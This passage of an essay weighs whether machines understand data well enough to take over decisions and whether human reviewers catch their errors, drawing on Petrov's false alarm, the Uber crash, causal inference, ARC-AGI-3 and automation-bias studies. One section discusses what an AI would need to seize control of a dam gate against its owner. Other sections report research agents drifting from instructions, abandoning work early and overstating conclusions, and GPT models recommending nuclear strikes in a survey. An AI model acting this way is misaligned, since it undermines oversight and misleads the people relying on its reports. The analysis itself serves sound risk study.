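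Petrov reported a false alarm, although the satellites, he said later, indicated an attack "with the highest degree of certainty". His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing unusual. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launch before reporting.

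The fact that only five missiles appeared can greatly lower the estimated chance of a real attack. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Then a 1% chance of attack falls to about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The computer could not make this adjustment unless its designers had included some theory of how countries start wars.

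The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Pavel Podvig runs, praises Petrov's judgement but disputes the popular story that he saved the world by averting a war. An alarm of this kind went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could add his assessment but not hold the alarm back. At least three command centres stood above his, and only the top leadership could order a launch. Chatham House, a British think tank, by contrast treats the incident as a case of relying on people as gatekeepers.

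The Soviet Union did not plan to launch on a warning alone, as Podvig explains. In peacetime, its missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders believed an alarm, they could send a "preliminary command" that would open the channels for such an order. They would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then they could choose not to respond.

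In the calculation, the explosions served as the second detector. Sunlight on clouds cannot imitate an explosion, so the two detectors had almost no causes of error in common. Waiting for explosions meant letting the first missiles land, but Soviet planners thought they could still retaliate. One document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

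So people could have intervened at several points in 1983, and they had time because the designers had refused to let warning data trigger a launch. Soviet officials did discuss a more automatic system, often called the Dead Hand, in which a reserve command post would send the launch order once certain conditions held. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way.

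How close the alarm came to causing a war is still uncertain. Podvig warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents, and that most of what people know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project is confident that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but also admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. Another officer might well have done so. The system's designers took pride in the fact that computers made the assessment, and contradicting the computer took courage. (A later section describes an experiment that tested how people respond to early warnings.)

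### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other (an object of unknown type) |
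| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, now in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car, travelling at about 44 miles an hour, was still some 110 metres away, but the software went wrong in classifying her. Each time her label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been and predicted her path afresh. The software treated an object labelled "other" with no history as stationary. If it had tracked her positions regardless of the label, it would have had several seconds of evidence that something was moving steadily into the car's lane.

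The NTSB found that Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This design gap was perhaps not distribution shift in the strict sense, which concerns training data, but the effect is similar. When a system encounters a situation its makers left out, it forces that situation into one of its existing categories.

The dam's flood model could have the same problem. Suppose it was trained on 30 years of records, and then a wildfire strips the hills upstream. Bare ground holds less water, so much more of the same rain now runs into the river. The model still gets correct readings from every gauge, and it still predicts a small flood. Its accuracy over those 30 years doesn't show that this prediction is right, because none of those years followed a fire.

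Uber's software had one more delay. When it detected a hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because the software often detected hazards that were not there, and the car would otherwise have braked or swerved violently in response. Like whoever set the threshold for the dam's flood alarm, Uber's engineers had to trade false alarms against missed hazards. They seem to have accepted slower braking in real emergencies because a person sat behind the wheel to deal with them.

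The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact. But the driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing little about the complacency that sets in when someone watches a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

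### Confident accounts of things that are not happening

The changing labels in the Uber crash could at least have warned anyone able to see them, but a system that settles on one wrong interpretation and states it clearly gives no such warning.

In Meyer's example, the Russian sentence "Aleksey liubit Natashu" means that Alex loves Natasha, and "Alekseia liubit Natasha" means that Natasha loves Alex. Russian shows who does what by word endings rather than word order. When Meyer tried both sentences, Google Translate rendered each as "Alex loves Natasha." The second translation was fluent, so a reader without Russian could not have told that it was backwards. Meyer asked readers to imagine the same error in a diplomatic message about which of two countries had attacked the other.

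Translation software has improved a lot since then and may well get this sentence right now. But the remaining errors are harder to spot, because people check less when a system is usually correct, and its wrong translations look as polished as its correct ones. The next section discusses whether machines now understand what they read.

The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 shows that false data can present a complete and realistic picture of an attack. Forden and colleagues describe missile crews on the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs after a warning that a massive Soviet strike was on its way. The cause, as Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, was a training tape. Because the tape was designed to be realistic, Petrov's reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack would not have helped. The computers showed exactly the kind of barrage he would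 have expected from a real enemy.

Going back to the sensors did help. The satellites and radars had registered no missiles, and the officials assessing the threat never moved on to the next stage, a conference on how to respond to an attack. The engineer at the dam makes the same kind of check when she phones the farmer. Such a check works only if people can still get at the original readings and have time to look at them.

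A number attached to an account does not make it safer unless people know what the number measures. "Confidence 94%" on the engineer's screen might mean that the gate should open in 94 out of 100 cases like this one, or only that tonight's readings look 94% like the floods in the training data. When floods are rare, the second can be true while a flood remains very unlikely, just as the chance of an attack can be only 1% after an alarm from a detector that catches 99% of attacks. An owner could find out which meaning is right by counting how often a flood occurred on nights when the screen showed about 94%.

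### A machine that argues for restraint

Better machine interpretation might also prevent disasters of this kind. In 2019 Jaganath Sankaran, a security policy specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, made this argument about nuclear warning systems in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*. He thought AI could only slightly speed up a system that already detects launches within seconds. He wanted an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, to look for evidence that an alert was false and present it to decision-makers who were too frightened to look for it themselves.

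Sankaran's argument starts from the weakness of the human check. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". The people who have resisted such claims had little evidence to support them. Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". That same autumn, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised against raising American readiness although parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because he did not know how nervous Soviet leaders were. It is hard to base a safety policy on people misjudging a situation in a way that happens to avoid disaster.

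Suppose such an algorithm recognises 90% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1% of real attacks. Over the 27,000 years in the earlier example, it would identify 9,000 of the 10,000 false alarms and dismiss one real attack. Since the danger here is a war started by mistake, that trade-off seems worthwhile, especially for a country whose forces could survive a first strike.

About 1,000 false alarms and 98 real ones would pass the algorithm's check, so an alarm that passes has roughly a 9% chance of signaling a real attack. A president who hears that an algorithm designed to catch false alarms did not reject this one may take that as proof of an attack, when the odds are still ten to one that there is none.

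Training the algorithm would also be difficult because there have been few serious false alarms and, as Wiener noted, no real nuclear wars to learn from. An algorithm trained on every case up to 1982 might have learned nothing about sunlight on clouds. An enemy who knew how the algorithm worked might also try to make a real attack look like a false alarm. People would still have to interpret an unexplained result of "probably false", so Sankaran's proposal seems most useful if the algorithm has to give reasons they can check, such as that radar has detected nothing.

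### AI in nuclear warning in 2025 and 2026

The United States was modernising its nuclear command system and intended to include AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised that a person would stay in the loop wherever an action was critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser writing for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the statement as a sign of growing momentum. Cotton also said that he needed more data scientists and spoke of bridging the gap toward adopting AI, which suggests that much of the work remained.

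A few months earlier, Congress had included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That covers the last of the four stages from signal to action. It does much less about the second, in which software combines readings from many sensors and classifies them as a launch, a decoy or an atmospheric effect. Cotton's word "informing" covers more of the process, but a person involved at the second stage could still have only the machine's summary to rely on.

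Hays expects AI to bring both benefits and risks. If engineers design and operate it correctly, it could make warning data clearer, leaving more time for more people to confer. An intercontinental attack may allow only 15 to 30 minutes in all. But AI could also pass false positives from one allied network to another, and an enemy could poison its training data or manipulate the data that allies share. If two allies' systems both raised the alarm, each ally might treat the other's alarm as confirmation even though both systems had relied on the same corrupted source, as in the last row of the table for two detectors.

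The danger of a misread warning depends on how a country responds to it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project says the American system can launch on warning. Hays says the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions or ride out the attack.

Russia's declared policy, at least, has moved towards acting on data. Under its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and that the old reasons for waiting still hold, so the actual procedure has probably changed little. If he is wrong, Russia has given up the check that protected it best in 1983, and a launch could depend on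 whether a person in Moscow or a program reads the data correctly within a few minutes.

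## Whether machines understand data well enough to take over decisions

The first of the four versions of the reply rests on a simple argument:

1. Taking over a decision requires understanding what the data mean.
2. Machines find patterns in data but do not understand what the data mean.
3. Therefore machines cannot take over decisions.

A machine might take over a decision by seizing it from people who wanted to keep it, or because people handed it over. The second way does not require a machine that can outwit people. Boeing, for example, gave its MCAS software the power to push an aircraft's nose down.

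### Reckoning and judgment

The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave the most ambitious defence of the second premise. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book, he distinguished two kinds of intelligence: reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, and judgment, which is fair-minded, deliberate thought that fits the situation and rests on "ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith expected AI to produce reckoning systems that would change the world, but he thought nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgment.

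The difference is in how a thinker relates to what the data describe. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith's remark that most computer systems "represent the world in ways that matter to us, not to them". For Smith, a system with judgment must be able to tell appearance from reality and must care about the difference. The engineer who phones the farmer does both. She suspects that the gauge reading doesn't match the river, and she checks because people live below the dam.

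Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, called Smith's idea of judgment highly idealised. A tired engineer who opens the gate at four metres, following a manual's instruction, is hardly exercising judgment in Smith's sense, but she may still save the town. The town needs the gate to open at the right times, and an accurate reckoning system might manage that more often than a person who is capable of judgment but doesn't use it.

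Smith's defenders could answer that nobody can list in advance every situation in which reckoning will fail, such as when branches pile up against the gauge. That is a fair point, but it turns the argument into a claim about how often machines go wrong in unusual conditions, which people can test without settling whether machines care about anything.

Smith accepted something like the second premise but feared what the conclusion rules out. One of the two things that terrified him about AI was "that we will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment".

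### Why records do not show what an action will do

A narrower argument comes from the mathematics of cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions about data into three levels:

- Association: how does seeing X change the chance of Y? This is written P(Y | X).
- Intervention: what will happen to Y if somebody does X? This is written P(Y | do(X)).
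- Counterfactuals: given what did happen, what would have happened if somebody had acted differently?

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl thought the machine learning systems of 2018 worked almost entirely at the level of association. More data would not change this, because nobody can infer the effects of actions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data".

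Suppose the dam has records of 1,000 storms. In some, the engineers opened the gate early, and in some, the water came within a metre of the top, which counts as a near-overflow. The numbers are invented.

| Storm | Gate | Number of storms | Near-overflows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Opened early | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Severe | Kept shut | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Mild | Opened early | 100 | 1 | 1% |
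| Mild | Kept shut | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| All | Opened early | 250 | 31 | 12.4% |
| All | Kept shut | 750 | 44 | 5.9% |

A program given only the last two rows will find that near-overflows are twice as common when the gate opens early. This is correct as a prediction, so someone who hears that the engineers opened the gate last night should worry more about the dam. But if the program uses the same figures to control the gate, it will keep the gate shut, which is the wrong choice in both kinds of storm.

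The figures mislead because engineers mostly open the gate before severe storms, and severe storms also cause near-overflows. Statisticians call this confounding. If storm severity is the only thing that affects both the gate and the outcome, Pearl's method gives this formula, in which z is the kind of storm:

**P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z), summed over each z**

Of all storms, 20% are severe and 80% are mild. So if the engineers always opened the gate early, the chance of a near-overflow would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%. If they always kept it shut, the chance would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6%. Opening early cuts the risk by almost two-thirds.

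Without a column for severity, a program given records of a million storms would only estimate the 12.4% more precisely. Even with that column, the records don't show that this is the right formula to use. If opening the gate caused severe storms, the same 1,000 records would mean that opening it really does double the risk. People know that gates don't cause storms, but that knowledge comes from outside the table.

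This is a strong argument against letting a system act on correlations, but it is weaker support for the second premise because it applies to any learner. A person who had only the last two rows of the table and didn't know what a dam was would make the same mistake. The argument identifies what a learner needs but doesn't show that machines can't have it. Designers can build in the fact that gates do not cause storms. Language models also learn from text in which people describe experiments and explain causes. Machines can also act and observe the results, as a child does when playing. Pearl himself wrote that AI planning systems gain knowledge of interventions by using the actions available to them.

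Learning by acting is a poor option at the dam, though. To learn what happens when the gate stays shut in severe storms, a system would have to keep it shut during some of them, and each trial would raise the chance of a near-overflow from 20% to 60%. It could practise in a simulator, but it would learn only as much about floods as the simulator's builders knew.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, add that people can believe things their data do not yet support, which they call a "data-belief asymmetry". In their example of heavier-than-air flight, anyone who extrapolated from the long record of failed flying machines would have predicted another failure. A person with a theory of why flight should work could design experiments and produce new data. Felin and Holweg think AI is largely backward-looking and imitative by comparison. If they are right, this limitation matters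 a great deal for catastrophic risk, because the worst events have the fewest records. People can use theory to reason about such events, as when an engineer works out how a dam that has never failed would break.

Part of their case rests on how differently people and machines learn. A child has heard about 36.5 million words by age five, while the large language models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion, roughly 350,000 times as many. This shows that the models learn less efficiently, but it is poor evidence that they end up understanding less, because a different way of learning may produce much the same ability.

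Arguments from particular failures have also become outdated. *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019) described Watson, an IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 by searching 200 million pages of text. Watson could not have answered a question that nobody had asked before, such as whether a crocodile can run a steeplechase, because that requires picturing the crocodile's short legs at the fence. Ordinary chatbots can now answer it. Bolander's general rule, that AI is easier to build for problems that are more well-defined and clearly delimited, has held up better, and the evidence from 2026 mostly fits it.

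### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games of the same name, designed by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation to test whether a player can work out what is going on without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible moves, but isn't told what the moves do or what counts as winning. The player has to try things, form a theory of the rules and use it to plan. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

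This comes close to data interpretation in the sense used here, since the player must infer what is happening from coloured cells. It also requires more than association, because the player learns by acting. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%, and the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach".

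By September, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second setup, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also wrote itself compact notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In a separate trial where it could run its own code, it wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what it then saw.

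This is hard to describe as finding patterns without understanding anything. Melanie Mitchell writes in her essay that AI does not yet have a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that helps with new situations. Astra's notes look a lot like a world model, at least of a small world.

The two scores differ because of memory. In the first setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the first setup. It should therefore be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement, rather than with the 99.9% that news reports used. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores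 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar changes to memory greatly raised the older model's results. How well a machine interprets data depends partly on the software around it, so a dam's owner who tests a model in one setup and installs it in another may learn little from the test.

Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. The foundation suspects this happened with earlier versions of its test, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour codes in its reasoning without being given them. For the new version, the designers required every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the test, so such training is less likely to explain most of the improvement.

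A larger limitation is that the games are much easier to deal with than a river. ARC Prize says that they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The picture on the screen is always accurate, so a player never has to check for a broken sensor. The game also pauses until the player moves, while a flood would keep rising. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests whether a system can handle something unfamiliar, which is only one of the problems that led to misread data in the Boeing, Uber and Soviet early-warning cases.

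### Drawing conclusions from experiments

Research is a harder test of interpretation, because a researcher has to decide what the evidence shows without a known answer to check against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

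The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One of their main criticisms was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

In the second paper, for example, the agent had to design a way of detecting distribution shift in a certain kind of model. It tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had read its data correctly, since the six approaches did fail, but it drew far too broad a conclusion from their failure.

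Another copy of the model, which the agent used as a reviewer, spotted the same flaw and objected that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics did not rule out the rest. The agent responded to such criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It never started again with a new approach, although it had more than 100 hours left when it abandoned the sixth. So the system could produce the right criticism without making good use of it. Even the criticism may be less impressive than it sounds, because the agent's own reviews never accepted any draft and so would have rejected a bad paper whether or not they had found its real flaw.

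These results show that strong engineering can occur alongside weak interpretation, but two research questions are too few to show how common this is. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, but the team did not test Astra. The original researchers had also spent far longer than six days on their papers.

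Feedback probably explains much of the contrast with ARC-AGI-3. A player with a wrong theory of a game finds out within a few moves, because the pieces do not go where the theory predicts. The agent's experiments, however, could not contradict its claim that no detector would ever work. A gate system at the dam would get quick feedback on ordinary nights, when it could check each forecast against the river a few hours later, but almost none on the kind of flood that breaks dams. Its owner should therefore expect it to read the river well most of the time, but should not assume that this skill extends to such a flood.

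### Being able to decide and being allowed to

The second premise is therefore too sweeping. Some machines now build and test theories of unfamiliar situations, although they can still draw bad conclusions when nothing corrects them. The argument would fail even if the second premise were true, because the first premise rests on a confusion between making a decision and making it well.

A machine can be put in charge of a decision without understanding anything, as long as somebody connects it to what it controls. A float on a chain opens a gate this way, and Knight Capital's software made trades that nobody at Knight wanted. Deciding well does require understanding, either in the machine or in the people who designed it.

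People may make that connection too early. Bolander warned that organisations might fully automate crucial decisions before anyone had fixed AI's weaknesses, or without even knowing about them. Commercial pressure and marketing both encourage this. OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", using the word that Smith reserved for what machines lack. Its evidence is its own test of whether the model keeps to the task it has permission to do, in which Astra never went beyond its target. This is reassuring about obedience, but a gate system could follow its instructions and still misinterpret the river data.

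Weak understanding offers some protection against a machine that tries to seize control. To take over the gate against its owner's wishes, a system would have to work out who could stop it, predict what they would notice and stick to a plan for days or weeks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at this kind of work. They drifted away from explicit instructions and left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. Such failings would hamper a harmful plan as much as a useful one. But Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that machines are quickly getting better at learning how an unfamiliar environment works, so this protection may not last.

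The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Melanie Mitchell also quotes, gave a different reason not to worry: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." But a system can pursue a goal effectively without caring about it. A chess program doesn't care about winning, yet it beats people who do, and Astra worked out how to win games without being told their goals.

Weak understanding makes accidents more likely wherever a machine already has authority, because it raises e, the chance that a decision is wrong, in the formula for expected catastrophes. The resulting harm depends on how much people trust the machine. People would never give control of the gate to a system that misread the river every second night, but they might well give it to one that misread the river one night in a thousand, or about once every three years. The risk of accidents may therefore be highest when machines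 interpret data well enough for people to trust them with decisions, but still make too many errors for that trust to be justified.

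## Whether people who read the output can stop a bad decision

A trusted machine that still makes mistakes is less dangerous if somebody checks its output before anyone acts on it, which is the second version of the reply. To stop a bad decision, a reviewer needs four things:

1. time to check the output before it takes effect
2. evidence that does not come from the machine
3. the skill to judge the output against that evidence
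4. the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper

To stop a bad decision, a reviewer needs four things at once: time, information, experience and the freedom to overrule the machine without being punished for a mistake. An engineer at a dam who has half an hour, a reading from a mill and twenty years of experience will probably still approve the machine's decision if she expects to lose her job for wrongly overruling it.

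If each condition held on 90% of occasions, independently of the others, all four would hold on only about 66% (0.9^4). In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because an emergency leaves less time, cuts phone lines and makes refusing more frightening. All four therefore hold on more than 66% of occasions, but the failures are concentrated in emergencies, when review matters most.

### The Patriot shootdowns

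In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe went wrong, and the organisation routinely relied on the automated settings.

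The first aircraft was a British Tornado with a crew of two. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile diving towards the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

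The battery's operators had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time, little evidence from outside the battery and little practice at spotting this kind of mistake. A person in the loop made the decision to fire, but seems to have had little basis for deciding otherwise.

People who review a machine's output can add errors as well as remove them, because they sometimes reject output that is right. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

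### An experiment with a false nuclear warning

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's 2024 summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's in 1983. Each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

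One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, although Tao had manipulated it. The assessment drew on the same 25 indicators, so it contained no secret information. It was reliable in all four early crises for one of these groups, but for the other it once reported an absurdly high risk when the indicators were calm.

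In the fifth crisis the indicators again suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| What people had seen before | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that was reliable four times | 31.4% |
| An AI that failed once in four | 9.1% |

The machine's reliable record more than tripled the share of people who started a nuclear war despite the evidence in front of them. One visible failure removed the effect. This is a clear case of automation bias, because people could read the data and it contradicted the machine.

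These percentages come from small groups. They are consistent with 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people launching. With groups this small, the true gap in launch rates between people with no AI and people with a reliable one could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

About 69% of the people with the reliable AI refused, so reading the output stopped most of the bad decisions. That rate would be excellent for blocked card payments but can be far too low for nuclear weapons. The invented missile detector described earlier gives a false alarm about once every 2.7 years. If one person decided each time, and 31.4% of such people launched, a mistaken war would start about every nine years. If 9.1% launched, one would start about every thirty years, which is still far too often.

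Those intervals are not a forecast, because the experiment was a survey. About 68% of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 9% had a connection to the armed forces. The survey tested them on only one crisis. Real leaders might take more care because lives would depend on their choice. But they would also be under much more stress, might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four crises, and could not personally read thousands of indicators. Tao thinks the true effect could be larger or smaller.

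The experiment also had no group that received the same wrong assessment from a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people deferred to the machine because it was a machine or would have deferred to any adviser who had been right four times in a row.

Tao also ran the survey on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. Neither launched without it. These results are dated, since both models are several generations old.

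### Advice from machines and advice from people

Kahn and colleagues did compare machine advice with human advice, in a less dramatic task. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and classified it as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

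Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the comparison group changed 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when they read that testing was still going on.

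So some of what Tao measured may be ordinary deference to an adviser with a good record. That does not make the deference much less dangerous, because copies of one program are more likely than human analysts to give the same wrong advice at the same time.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to be out of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the figures were about 8% and 18%. That suggests cadets caught roughly 92% of the wrong advice and the public roughly 82%. These rates are probably slightly too high, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI would not count as having followed it.

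They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would be a serious drawback of review. That figure may be too high, because the number of trials in the calculation is about what one would expect if it included cases where the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who already agrees with the advice has no reason to switch.

The cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the comparison group. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart cannot check whether the machine has identified them correctly. But once the researchers had accounted for which group a person belonged to, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so skill at the task is not the whole explanation.

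Military training may also explain part of the difference. But the cadets all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove what caused the difference.

The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults, which found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern holds for training, a one-hour introduction to a new system could leave reviewers more trusting and no better at catching its errors.

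Accuracy can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose the dam's machine improves until it errs a tenth as often, but the engineers relax and catch 50% of its errors instead of 90%. The share of decisions that are wrong and get through falls from 0.01% to 0.005%. The town is safer, but an owner who assumed that the engineers would stay equally alert would have expected the share to fall to 0.001%.

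### When a reviewer makes a machine more accurate

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

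The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). So an organisation that cared only about average performance in these tasks would usually have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI's advice produced a further gain over the people alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding the people produced a loss compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same design:

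| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the bird pictures, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every hundred. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected, a net loss of four right answers in every hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

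This is a problem for the second version of the reply, because organisations most want to hand over the tasks that machines now do better than people. If the dam's machine forecasts floods better than any engineer, an engineer who is free to change its decisions may make them worse on average.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 later papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

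Experiments like these mostly reward average accuracy, so they can undervalue people who prevent rare catastrophes. An engineer at a dam might make nine of the machine's ordinary decisions worse in a year but stop one that would have destroyed the town. That engineer would have made the dam much safer despite lowering the machine's average accuracy.

### How often people approve what agents do

An AI coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. People often cite such figures as proof that users approve without looking.

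The figure is weak evidence of this, as was the Durham officers' frequent agreement with HART, their tool for predicting reoffending. Suppose that one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely separates the best reviewer from the worst. Users who refuse 7% are probably refusing mostly for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different solution. (A later section discusses tests that plant errors to see how many of them reviewers catch.)

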